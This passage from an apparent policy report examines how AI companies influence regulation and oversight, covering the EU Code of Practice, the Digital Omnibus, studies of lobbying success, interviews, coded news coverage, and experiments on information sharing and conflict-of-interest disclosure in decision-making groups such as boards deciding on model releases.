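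Google and Microsoft signed despite the outside evaluation and the stricter opt-out rule, which limits how badly the industry can have lost. But outsiders don't know which demands would have made the companies refuse, so they can't tell whether the drafters conceded just enough to get the signatures or much more than they needed to.

Meta's refusal is weak evidence about the final text, because the company had announced in February, five months before publication, that it would not sign. Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that the Commission weakened its own position by treating signatures as the measure of success. The Commission could have adopted a stricter code without signatures, since the AI Act binds every company that sells in Europe whether or not it signs.

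### The Digital Omnibus and its matching requests

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would loosen several EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection rules. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* compared eight of the proposed changes with the position papers of technology companies and their trade associations. Five of the changes concerned privacy and three concerned the AI Act.

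The closest match between a submission and a draft involves a public register. Companies may decide for themselves that an AI system of a kind the Act lists as high-risk is harmless, but they must then record it in an EU database. The Commission proposed deleting that duty, which is exactly what the trade association Dot Europe had requested. Another association, DigitalEurope, had wanted to abolish both the mandatory registration of AI systems and the databases, so the proposal met only part of its request.

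The Commission's proposal also matches industry requests fairly well on timing. The Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's requirements by almost a year and a half. DigitalEurope and CCIA, another industry association, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards were ready. Meta had wanted the whole Act paused.

Other matches are loose. Google asked for the right to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when a person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection, a test the German government had lobbied for. On automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without human involvement, the campaigners acknowledge that insurers' lobbying seems to have been decisive. In the technology industry paper they quote,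 the complaint is only that definitions in three laws overlap.

The comparison is useful for showing where the proposals suit the industry, but it cannot measure how successful the companies' lobbying was, because it starts from changes the Commission made and matches them to companies that wanted them. If the Commission accepted eight requests out of ten, the companies had great influence, but if it accepted eight out of two hundred, it refused nearly all of them. The analysis also leaves out what consumer groups, small firms and governments asked for. DigitalEurope responded in February 2026 with a statement clarifying its positions (DigitalEurope (2026)).

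Companies' own documents would allow a fuller count. When EU institutions negotiated the AI Act in 2023, Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its preferred wording beside each institution's version of dozens of articles. A researcher could record, for each row, whether the final law moved towards Meta's wording. In some rows, Meta would not have got what it wanted. Meta, Google and Microsoft all opposed making developers disclose the copyrighted material they train on, but the Act still requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

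Academic work on AI consultations has not closed this gap. Tran and colleagues, for instance, did not trace the American comments they studied through to the final rules. Studies that start from the requests and follow what happened to them come from other fields.

### Four studies of lobbying success

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 rules that American agencies issued between 1994 and 2001, and almost 1,700 comments on them. They coded whether the writer of each comment wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule was stricter or looser than the proposal. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but the researchers found no similar response to other groups. Business had more influence where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

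In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied the files on 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from American industry. Industry had about 84 informal contacts per rule with the Environmental Protection Agency before the agency published a proposal, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Industry then sent about 81% of the written comments and public interest groups 4%. About four-fifths of the significant changes between proposal and final rule weakened the rule.

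For *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), the political scientist Heike Klüver compared 56 EU legislative proposals with the consultation responses of about 2,700 interest groups. Klüver used software to place the documents on a scale based on how often they used particular words, and counted a group as successful if the law moved closer to the group's position. Representing business made little difference by itself. Groups succeeded more often when their whole side, including groups they had never spoken to, gave officials more information and had more public support and economic power.

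In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall examined 70 proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed officials, who placed the groups' positions and the outcome on a scale, rather than relying on the words in documents. Business was often less successful than citizen groups, partly because it was frequently defending the existing rules while the Commission and the European Parliament wanted new ones.

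| Study | Sample | Compared the outcome with | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | More than 30 American rules | The agency's published proposal | Business |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 American air pollution rules | The agency's published proposal | Industry |
| Klüver | 56 EU proposals | The text at an earlier stage | The side with more information, public support and economic weight |
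| Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall | 70 EU proposals | What would apply without the new law | Often citizen groups |

### Why business wins in some studies and loses in others

Much of the disagreement comes from the third column. In the example at the start of this section, the firm gained 30 points and the campaign group lost 30, because the starting point was a first draft at 80. If there had been no rule before, the starting point would be 0, and the same final text would make the group the winner. The firm, which wants 20, would have begun 20 points away and ended 30 away, losing 10 points. The group would have begun 100 points away and ended 50 away, gaining 50.

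Comparing the final rules with the draft is better for studying what happens during a consultation, while comparing them with the existing law is better for asking whether regulation is growing against an industry's wishes. The two comparisons can give different results because a company can fail to prevent a rule and still win most of the arguments about what goes into it.

Groups can also influence a rule before the draft is published. If the air pollution officials had been thinking of 95 and came down to 80 after dozens of calls with industry, a study that starts at 80 misses the first 15 points. So the comparisons by Yackee and Yackee and by Wagner and colleagues may understate how much industry gained. In the EU study, officials' current opinions of the result could also affect their accounts of where groups stood.

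The kind of rule matters too. Few people follow the drafting of a limit on toxic emissions from one type of factory, and public interest groups submitted no comments on roughly half of the air pollution rules. EU laws pass through an elected parliament, where citizen groups can embarrass politicians who ignore them. The Code of Practice had features of both. Its text was technical and its drafters were unelected, but it drew hundreds of participants and a good deal of press attention.

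Klüver's result fits the code's outcomes best. On copyright, the developers faced authors, publishers and film and music companies, which have money, lawyers and public sympathy, and the final text was stricter than the third draft on two points. On discrimination, the developers faced mainly rights groups, and discrimination stayed off the list of risks. Many researchers supported outside evaluation, and they understood the tests and could answer the technical objections. Three issues are too few to confirm the pattern, and the copyright owners still lost on datasets and publication.

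Choosing a baseline for the code is harder than for most rules, because the AI Act's duties would have applied to developers without it. Even the weakened final text requires a lot of developers compared with the Act's bare wording, though on several points it requires less than the second draft. The right comparison is with what the AI Office would have required if there had been no code, but officials never had to write that down, so a researcher would have to guess.

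## What insiders and news reports say: interviews and coded coverage

Comparing drafts shows how a rule changed, but not how companies and officials dealt with each other beforehand. To find out, some researchers have interviewed people who work on the rules, and others have sorted news articles by the company tactics they describe.

### Seventeen interviews on American AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the main early study of the United States, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. The researchers found interviewees at relevant public and civil-society institutions, on lists of AI policy experts, and through web searches and referrals. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four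 with European and British organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

The interviewers asked the experts what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were taking part in the debate, and what those companies wanted. Then they showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most at the time, and six came up most often.

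| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | Telling officials that regulation would cost the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Put their case to officials directly | Private meetings and dinners, which politicians find it awkward to refuse |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape the research that officials rely on | Sharing computing power that universities lack, which favours research useful to the company |
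| Information management | 9 | Choose what officials find out | Publishing less about GPT-4 than OpenAI had about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for fame and expertise | Politicians echoing executives' views to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Win favourable coverage | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |

Several of these channels depend on companies knowing more than the officials they deal with. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A legislator who can't tell which is which has to accept or reject all of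 it.

More technical staff would help, but companies sometimes pay for them. According to the same staffer, extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That could reflect the funders' influence, or people who understood the technology may have seen why a proposal wouldn't work.

Nine experts said that companies withhold information or share it selectively, but only one mentioned information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess. That expert cited the large number of industry comments on a federal framework for managing AI risks. Wagner called overload information capture, but Wei and colleagues use that term for a broader category that also includes agenda-setting and information management. Tran and colleagues found little sign of overload in the comments they studied. Missing information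 may therefore be a bigger problem for overseers than overload.

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which is central to Stigler's theory. One said developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so they were not trying to shut out rivals. That reason no longer holds, because developers have since found plenty of paying customers. Another thought the idea made no sense because a licence fee would add little to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

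### Why fifteen mentions are not fifteen victories

Nearly all the experts thought companies engaged in agenda-setting and considered it important, but their answers don't show that a rule changed as a result. The category is also broad, covering a speech about China, a workshop on AI risks and a company's own safety policy, so almost anybody who follows AI policy can think of an example. Deliberately delaying a committee's work is much more specific, and one expert mentioned it.

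Experts can also report only what they have seen or heard about. If a company privately threatened to close an office in a senator's state and the senator gave in, perhaps four people would know. Experts are far more likely to remember a dinner for thirty guests, even if it changed nobody's mind. The sample is also small, with only 17 interviews, and the gap between academic capture and media capture is three people.

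Even quite specific stories tend to show only that a company gained access. One expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The aide's move may have won Microsoft the second seat, but nobody said what the second representative achieved.

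Wei and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their sample was not random and that they left out industry influence that benefits the public. They also warn readers not to conclude that companies have already captured American AI policy. Most of their interviewees did not think this had happened, though many worried about the extent of the industry's influence. The researchers chose interviews because most information about lobbying is private. That is a good reason, but it is also a reason to include people from the developers, who know which of their requests officials turned down.

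### A hundred news articles and 27 patterns

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation. The team used these discussions and earlier research on tobacco, drug and oil companies to list 27 patterns in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

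They applied the list to two sets of articles. One set had 25, which the team drew at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned capture. The other had 75 Reuters articles, which the team selected in stages:

- They searched Google News for AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK during three periods. These covered the UK's AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the summit in South Korea (April to June 2024), and the summit in France (January to March 2025). The search returned 24,629 results.
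- They kept only Reuters, which an earlier comparison of news sites had rated the most reliable, and only articles with at least one of 17 terms in the title. That left 683.
- They judged 181 of these relevant and credible from their titles, and sampled 75 across the three periods.

They found 249 instances of the patterns, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Patterns that shape public debate were the most common group, followed by evasion of the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in about 17% of the articles and interpreted them in self-serving ways in 14%. People most often justified such conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation (16%) or that it is red tape (15%).

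Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, or about two out of 75. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Researchers interested in capture presumably notice and share stories about lobbyists, while Reuters reports on lawsuits, summits and announcements, and a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official is seldom news. The 3% is therefore no reason to think that lobbying is rare, and the ranking of patterns mostly reflects what makes the news.

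The choice of search terms probably matters too. Nine of the 17 were names of technology companies or Elon Musk, and none was the name of a campaign group or regulator. The search would have excluded an article headed "Consumer groups win stricter AI testing".

### How far the coders agreed

Two members of the team read each article separately and chose labels from the list. Their labels matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and had none in common for 35. The two readers then discussed every difference, and the team discarded any label that either reader still thought had too little evidence.

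Some disagreements were oversights, and others came from unclear definitions. For example, one reader classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. The team decided that coercion requires an explicit threat and dropped the label. Such discussions probably made the final labels more consistent. But the people who settled the disagreements had also designed the categories, so an outsider who followed the written definitions might well have produced a different list.

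The researchers deserve credit for publishing such unflattering figures. Wei and colleagues describe agreement between their own coders as very high but give no number, so readers can't compare the two.

### A list with no place for defeats

The 27 patterns cover what companies and governments do, but not whether companies get what they want. An article about the developers' failed attempt to have outside evaluation deleted from the Code of Practice would still count as an instance of lobbying. A company that complains of unfair rules falls under "playing victim", whether or not the complaint is justified or anyone listens. An article about a company breaking privacy law can count under "disregard existing laws" even if a regulator fined the company heavily, which is evidence that enforcement works.

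One pattern covers government officials who repeat the industry's arguments while ignoring or belittling others. A minister who has wanted lighter regulation for twenty years would fit this pattern even if no company had ever influenced them.

Birhane and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They call their study descriptive, say that it does not try to measure how much capture occurs, and accept that it cannot link the patterns to regulators' decisions. They also suggest that coverage from other countries and news agencies might give different results. The list is therefore useful as a guide to what to look for. But their conclusion urges policymakers to treat the extent of capture as an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with a study that does not measure that extent. A count that leaves out the industry's defeats can't establish an emergency, though there may be one.

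The researchers point out that companies also influence the press, and cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate sources were by far the most quoted. Reporters may therefore miss some capture as well as give too much space to conflict. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares AI companies' techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The resemblance alone proves little, because trade unions and environmental charities also lobby, commission research and run public campaigns.

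A better test would have coders who did not design the list record what each company and campaign group wanted and whether it got it.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

Interviews are more persuasive when people admit something that reflects badly on their own employer. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at commercial AI laboratories and three outside specialists about involving the public in AI development. The employees mostly saw public participation as good, but said that it was expensive and scattered across their companies, and that firms had no incentive to be open about it. The researchers concluded that these efforts gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

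The interviews ended in January 2023, but later work suggests the same. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. They also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving outsiders to share out power over decisions.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who had involved it |
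|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected who are not users | 32% | 11% |

Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The most common reason for involving anyone was to understand people's needs (58%), and only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Outsiders usually came in to test a prototype, after managers had decided what the system was for. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

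This is consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder. The outsiders can influence a button or a menu, but not whether the company builds the system.

Both samples are skewed. Groves and colleagues recruited people with a known interest in participation, and Kallina and colleagues interviewed survey respondents who had volunteered. Such people may be more frustrated than their colleagues. But they are also the most likely to remember an occasion when the public changed a product, and they reported few, which suggests such occasions are rare. The larger weakness is that 99 of the 130 survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and worked in many industries. The survey is therefore better evidence about ordinary AI software than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

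In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study based on 12 interviews, practitioners tried to arrange more meaningful participation for people other than a system's main users, but struggled to do it at the scale needed to inform everyone whose data they used.

### Insiders on the standards committees

Interviews matter even more for standards, because the committees publish so little. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most of the experts interviewed about JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, described the barriers to civil society as prohibitive. They blamed the time required, the complicated and opaque process, and the dominance of industry. Representatives of the consumer group ANEC agree in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, and add that civil-society members have much less technical knowledge. The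 fund had paid for ANEC's expert on the committee, so both the fund and ANEC had some reason to stress how hard the work is.

According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), staff at large technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on standards. This is a maximum, and a typical figure would be more useful.

People who aren't campaigning on the issue also see participation as a problem. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, held 50 interviews about international standards, using bias in language models as their case. They interviewed people who write standards, people who use them and people at rival organisations, because the writers have an interest in producing more. One interviewee joked that some standards writers see every problem as a nail for ISO, the international standards body, to hammer. The interviewees named participation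 as one of four main weaknesses, alongside low adoption, questions of values and the speed of technical change.

Civil society groups may have more influence outside formal negotiations than in them. *Beyond Code* (2024), a small study from Geneva's Graduate Institute with six interviews, found that groups in the talks on the AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty had formal access but little direct influence. They had more success through public pressure and by shaping what negotiators discussed. Companies also try to set the agenda, so a study that covers only industry will make agenda-setting look like something only companies do.

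Officials also influence the committees. Hennessy and Mügge (2026) report in *European standardization in flux* that the European Commission admits intervening in the AI standards in exceptional ways. Its staff joined working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Counting company seats does not capture this influence. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw propose that the Commission go further and preside over the drafting of standards that affect people's rights.

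Hennessy and Mügge relied partly on ten interviews, all off the record because the people they approached would not speak freely otherwise. They checked the interviews against more than fifty public documents wherever they could. But if an interviewee described a private conversation between an official and an engineer, other researchers cannot ask either of them about it.

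## Experiments on groups whose members know different things

Interviews can show that a company knew more than the officials it dealt with, but not what the officials would have decided if everybody had known the same things. Experimenters can find out by running the same decision many times with the facts divided differently among the participants.

### A release decision with the reasons split up

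Suppose three directors must release a model now or delay it. There are four good reasons to release it and seven equally good reasons to delay. All three know every reason to release and one of the reasons to delay. Each also knows two reasons to delay that the others have not heard. One has read the security tests, another has talked to the staff who would monitor the model, and the third has seen complaints from early users.

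| | Reasons to release | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| What each director knows | 4 | 3 |
| What the three know between them | 4 | 7 |

Each of the three directors arrives in favour of release, although the facts they know between them favour delay. To change sides, a director has to hear at least two of the four reasons for delay that only the other two directors know.

Suppose each director has a 30% chance of mentioning any reason they know. A reason that all three know then comes up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a reason that only one director knows comes up 30% of the time. A given director has about a 35% chance of hearing two or more new reasons to delay. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. If this lowers the chance of mentioning a reason to delay to 20%, the chance of hearing two or more new ones falls to 18%, even though nobody lies or hides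 anything.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this pattern of reasons in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* to explain why discussion might fail to correct a group's mistakes. Psychologists now call such a problem a hidden profile because no member can see the best option alone.

Stasser and Titus had 228 psychology students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive points, and B and C had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read only two of A's attractive points but all four of A's unattractive ones, though together they still had the full descriptions. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

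Discussion made the students' preferences slightly worse. In the groups whose papers favoured B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. The researchers had warned everybody that other members might have different information, so the students had a reason to ask what the others knew. All seven groups that found A had at least two members who preferred it from the start.

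### Later studies, including one of real directors

Later research has supported this result. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when they all had the same facts. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a larger share of that time on what everyone already knew. Adding members to an advisory panel may therefore bring in knowledge that mostly goes undiscussed.

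*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42, so differences in sharing statistically accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in performance. The correlation was higher (0.50) for sharing facts that only one member knew, and lower (0.21) when researchers measured performance by objective results such as profit. Groups also shared more when their members were alike, so panels designed to bring together different kinds of experts may share less.

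Most of these studies used students, but *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested experienced directors. In groups of three, 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profits worked on a hidden profile in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a management job. In a trial run, eight directors saw the complete files and all picked the same candidate. When each group member saw only part of the files, 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) picked that candidate, almost exactly the students' rate.

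In 35 of the groups, at least two of the three directors agreed before the discussion, and 29 of those groups kept the majority's choice. The directors were fairly confident in their decisions, and the groups that chose badly were about as confident as those that chose well. Coffeng and colleagues also gave half the groups a discussion procedure, either a sheet for listing pros and cons or a rule that each member speak for one candidate. These groups felt they had weighed the arguments more carefully, but 3 of 21 found the best candidate, compared with 5 of 21 without a procedure. The difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm, but a board chair who adopts one could easily assume that decisions have improved because the discussion feels more careful.

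Paying participants for good group decisions does not solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants according to the group's choice, and most groups still chose an inferior option. They attributed this more to memory errors than to motive. If one member misremembers a fact that everyone has read, somebody else can correct it, but nobody can correct a mistake about a fact that only one member has read. A committee of generalists likewise cannot correct its only technical expert's mistakes about facts that only the expert knows.

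Disagreement might help, since members who disagree have a reason to explain themselves, but the evidence is mixed. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, by Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, found that groups paid more attention to unshared facts when a minority dissented before the discussion. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups given papers that led members to disagree did no better than groups given papers that led them to agree. In seven of the Dutch groups, all three members started with different favourites, and none of those groups chose the best candidate. Dissent probably helps most when somebody in the group already prefers the right answer and has the facts to defend it.

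### Advisers who admit their bias

Hidden-profile experiments give everyone the same goal, but many people who advise AI overseers work for developers. A common remedy for this conflict of interest is to make them declare it. In the model of the biased expert, the listener knows how biased the expert is and allows for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can make that allowance.

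The 147 students guessed the value of jars of coins. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned money for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group of sessions, estimators received a note in large bold type about the payment for guesses that were too high. In another, nobody told them about it. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results.

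| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

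Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Two suggested reasons are that advisers may expect listeners to discount the advice, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4.

The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but mostly by luck rather than because disclosure worked. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth, even though individual guesses were further off. To remove this effect, the researchers also measured errors against the estimates of advisers with no conflict. By that standard, the average error was $3.41 with an unconflicted adviser, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

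The experiment had only 21 or 22 advisers in each conflicted group. The researchers also excluded two wild suggestions, one cent and $4,000, both from the same adviser in the disclosed group. The finding that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more has held up better than the finding that it harms their listeners. When a researcher repeated a later version of the experiment that used house prices, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, but disclosure had little or no effect on their listeners.

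### When disclosure makes advice harder to refuse

Other experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest can pressure people into following biased advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews a series in which one person advised another on which of two dice lotteries to enter. One lottery was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers earned a reward only if the other person chose the worse one. About 85% of those advisers recommended the worse lottery. When they did not mention the reward, 52% of the people they advised followed the recommendation. When they had to disclose it, 81% did, although those people trusted the advice less. Many felt uncomfortable about costing the adviser money.

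A test on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut gave a similar result. A man offered more than 250 passengers a choice of payment for completing a survey: $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% took the ticket when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it.

The pressure depends on who discloses the conflict and whether the adviser is present. When a third party told people about the adviser's reward, 52% followed the bad advice, compared with 84% when the adviser told them. In another version, 88% complied while the adviser was present, but only 50% stuck to that choice when they could revise it after the adviser had left. An oversight panel could easily copy both conditions by having its secretary circulate members' interests before the meeting and having members vote after the developer's staff have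 left the room.

Admitting a bias can also make a person seem more qualified. In a randomised experiment with about 450 men, Sah and colleagues showed videos of an actor playing a surgeon who described two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery because he knew more about it, 74% chose surgery, against 65% when he did not. The admission made him seem more expert. An engineer who tells a committee "I work on this model, so I'm biased" may get the same benefit.

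None of this means that secrecy is better. According to Sah, disclosure can improve advice in professions whose members expect to put clients first, and worsen it in those whose members expect to look after themselves. Advisers who know they will have to declare a conflict sometimes avoid it. In a field trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, some patients received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's payments from industry. About 57% were aware of the payments afterwards, yet they trusted their doctors as much as patients who had received no letter. The trial covered just over 1,900 patients, enough to detect quite a small change in trust.

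Evidence from disclosure laws is just as mixed. According to the summary in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while the federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had little effect on the average payment and led to higher payments to fewer doctors.

These studies test how a declaration affects the person who hears the advice. Campaigners who want consultants on Europe's AI standards committee to name their clients also want outsiders to be able to check who wrote a standard. The experiments give no reason to doubt that naming clients would allow this.

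### Who speaks and who is heard

Knowledge also has no effect if the person who has it never gets to speak. In 2012, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied this with 94 groups of five people, who discussed how to share money they would earn. The researchers varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote.

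Women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men on average, and other members named them as influential less often. The gap disappeared when women were few and the group had to decide unanimously, and when women were many and the group decided by majority. A unanimity rule gives the others a reason to listen to a lone member, because that member can block the decision.

The experiment was about gender, so it is only a guess that its results apply to a campaigner among company engineers. If they do, a single civil-society seat on a panel that decides by majority is close to the worst arrangement. European standards committees would look better because they work by consensus.

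Organizers of deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, put more effort into preventing domination. A random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, reads a briefing, talks in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and fills in the questionnaire again. Critics worry that richer and better-educated participants will win the others over. Fishkin and three colleagues looked for this in 21 such polls by comparing how opinions moved in each small group on each issue, a total of 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They found no routine or strong movement towards the views of the more advantaged members.

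Fishkin has an obvious interest in the method's success, but the result is plausible because participants don't have to agree on anything and give their final answers privately. The researchers measured changes of opinion, though, so educated members might have talked more without persuading anyone. The polls also don't test whether the briefing itself has a dominant influence, since everyone reads the same one.

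### Citizens' forums on AI

The briefing matters a lot when the subject is a company's own product. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use a user's past conversations and to behave like humans, as long as users knew.

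Organisers of deliberative polls normally ask an outside advisory group to check the briefing for balance. This protects participants from a slanted text, but the advisers can check only the facts they have. If a company left its internal research on users who become attached to chatbots out of the briefing, neither the advisers nor the citizens would know to ask about it. The citizens would then be like Arnstein's Providence residents, who could vote on a plan but not check its figures. Whoever picks the questions also has influence, because participants who are asked only how human a chatbot may seem cannot say that the company should not build it.

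Meta's actions are poor evidence that the forum changed anything. The company had launched chatbots with human personalities, some with celebrities' faces, a month before the forum. It later let its assistant remember details from past conversations, which the forum had approved, but OpenAI had given ChatGPT that ability first. A forum's influence would be much easier to see if a company published its plans beforehand and the citizens rejected one of them. These forums are a careful and unusually representative form of consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

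Stanford has since worked on a forum about AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Participants in a joint forum could make a demand of a whole industry, which would remove a company's excuse that it would lose customers by complying alone. But a joint forum also makes it easier for each company to wait for the others.

### From an afternoon to years on a board

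Experimenters design a hidden profile so that members' own information misleads them, so the 18% and 19% success rates don't estimate how often real boards decide correctly. If the seven reasons to delay and the four to release had been spread evenly among the directors, each would have arrived in favour of delay, and the board would have voted correctly without discussion. Nobody knows how many release decisions look like a hidden profile. Hidden profiles seem more likely where managers give each director a different part of the evidence, or where everyone reads the same optimistic summary and one member knows about a problem that it omits.

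Real boards have some advantages over the volunteers. Directors can usually keep their papers during the meeting, while the experimenters took away the volunteers' information sheets. If memory causes much of the failure, as Lightle and colleagues argue, this is a big difference. The Dutch directors also had only half an hour for the entire exercise, though the groups that talked for longer did not choose better.

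The effect of years spent together is harder to predict. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when some clues were divided among the members. This is encouraging for long-serving boards, but Coffeng and colleagues cite research that links familiarity to less sharing. Directors who know each other well may also avoid subjects they know annoy the chair.

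Long service should help directors judge a biased adviser, because they hear from the same managers every month and can remember who was wrong. In the coin experiment, estimators might get a different, anonymous adviser for each jar. But estimators who learned the true value after each of the last three jars did not improve, though Cain warns that three rounds are too few to settle the matter. Directors of an AI developer may also get worse feedback than the students, who could learn a jar's value the same afternoon. A manager's assurance that a model is safe can go untested for years if the danger is rare.

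Participants in hidden-profile experiments want the group to succeed, and they still fail to mention what they know. Managers who want a release to go ahead also have a motive to leave things out, so boards face an obstacle that the experiments don't include. Adding an independent expert to a board deals with the motive, but the board can still fail to use what the expert knows.

The trial run with the eight Dutch directors suggests a more direct remedy, giving every member the whole file. That works for ten facts about each of three candidates, but at a large developer somebody has to select what the directors read, and the people who want the launch should not be the only ones choosing. Boards could also measure the problem themselves. Each director would write down a preference and the reasons for it before the meeting, and the secretary would compare these notes with the minutes to find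 facts the board had but did not use, which are the reasons that appear in one director's notes but not in the minutes.

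## Other regulated fields: what changes when overseers gain seats, staff or money

Real AI overseers, unlike laboratory volunteers, face the consequences of their group's decisions, but there are only a few of them, each with different rules. Older fields have hundreds of similar boards, panels and commissions, and lawmakers sometimes give only some of them more seats, staff or money. The others show roughly what would have happened without the change, which outsiders can almost never find out about AI companies. But a result from electricity or medicine applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it also hold there.

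### Worker directors on German boards

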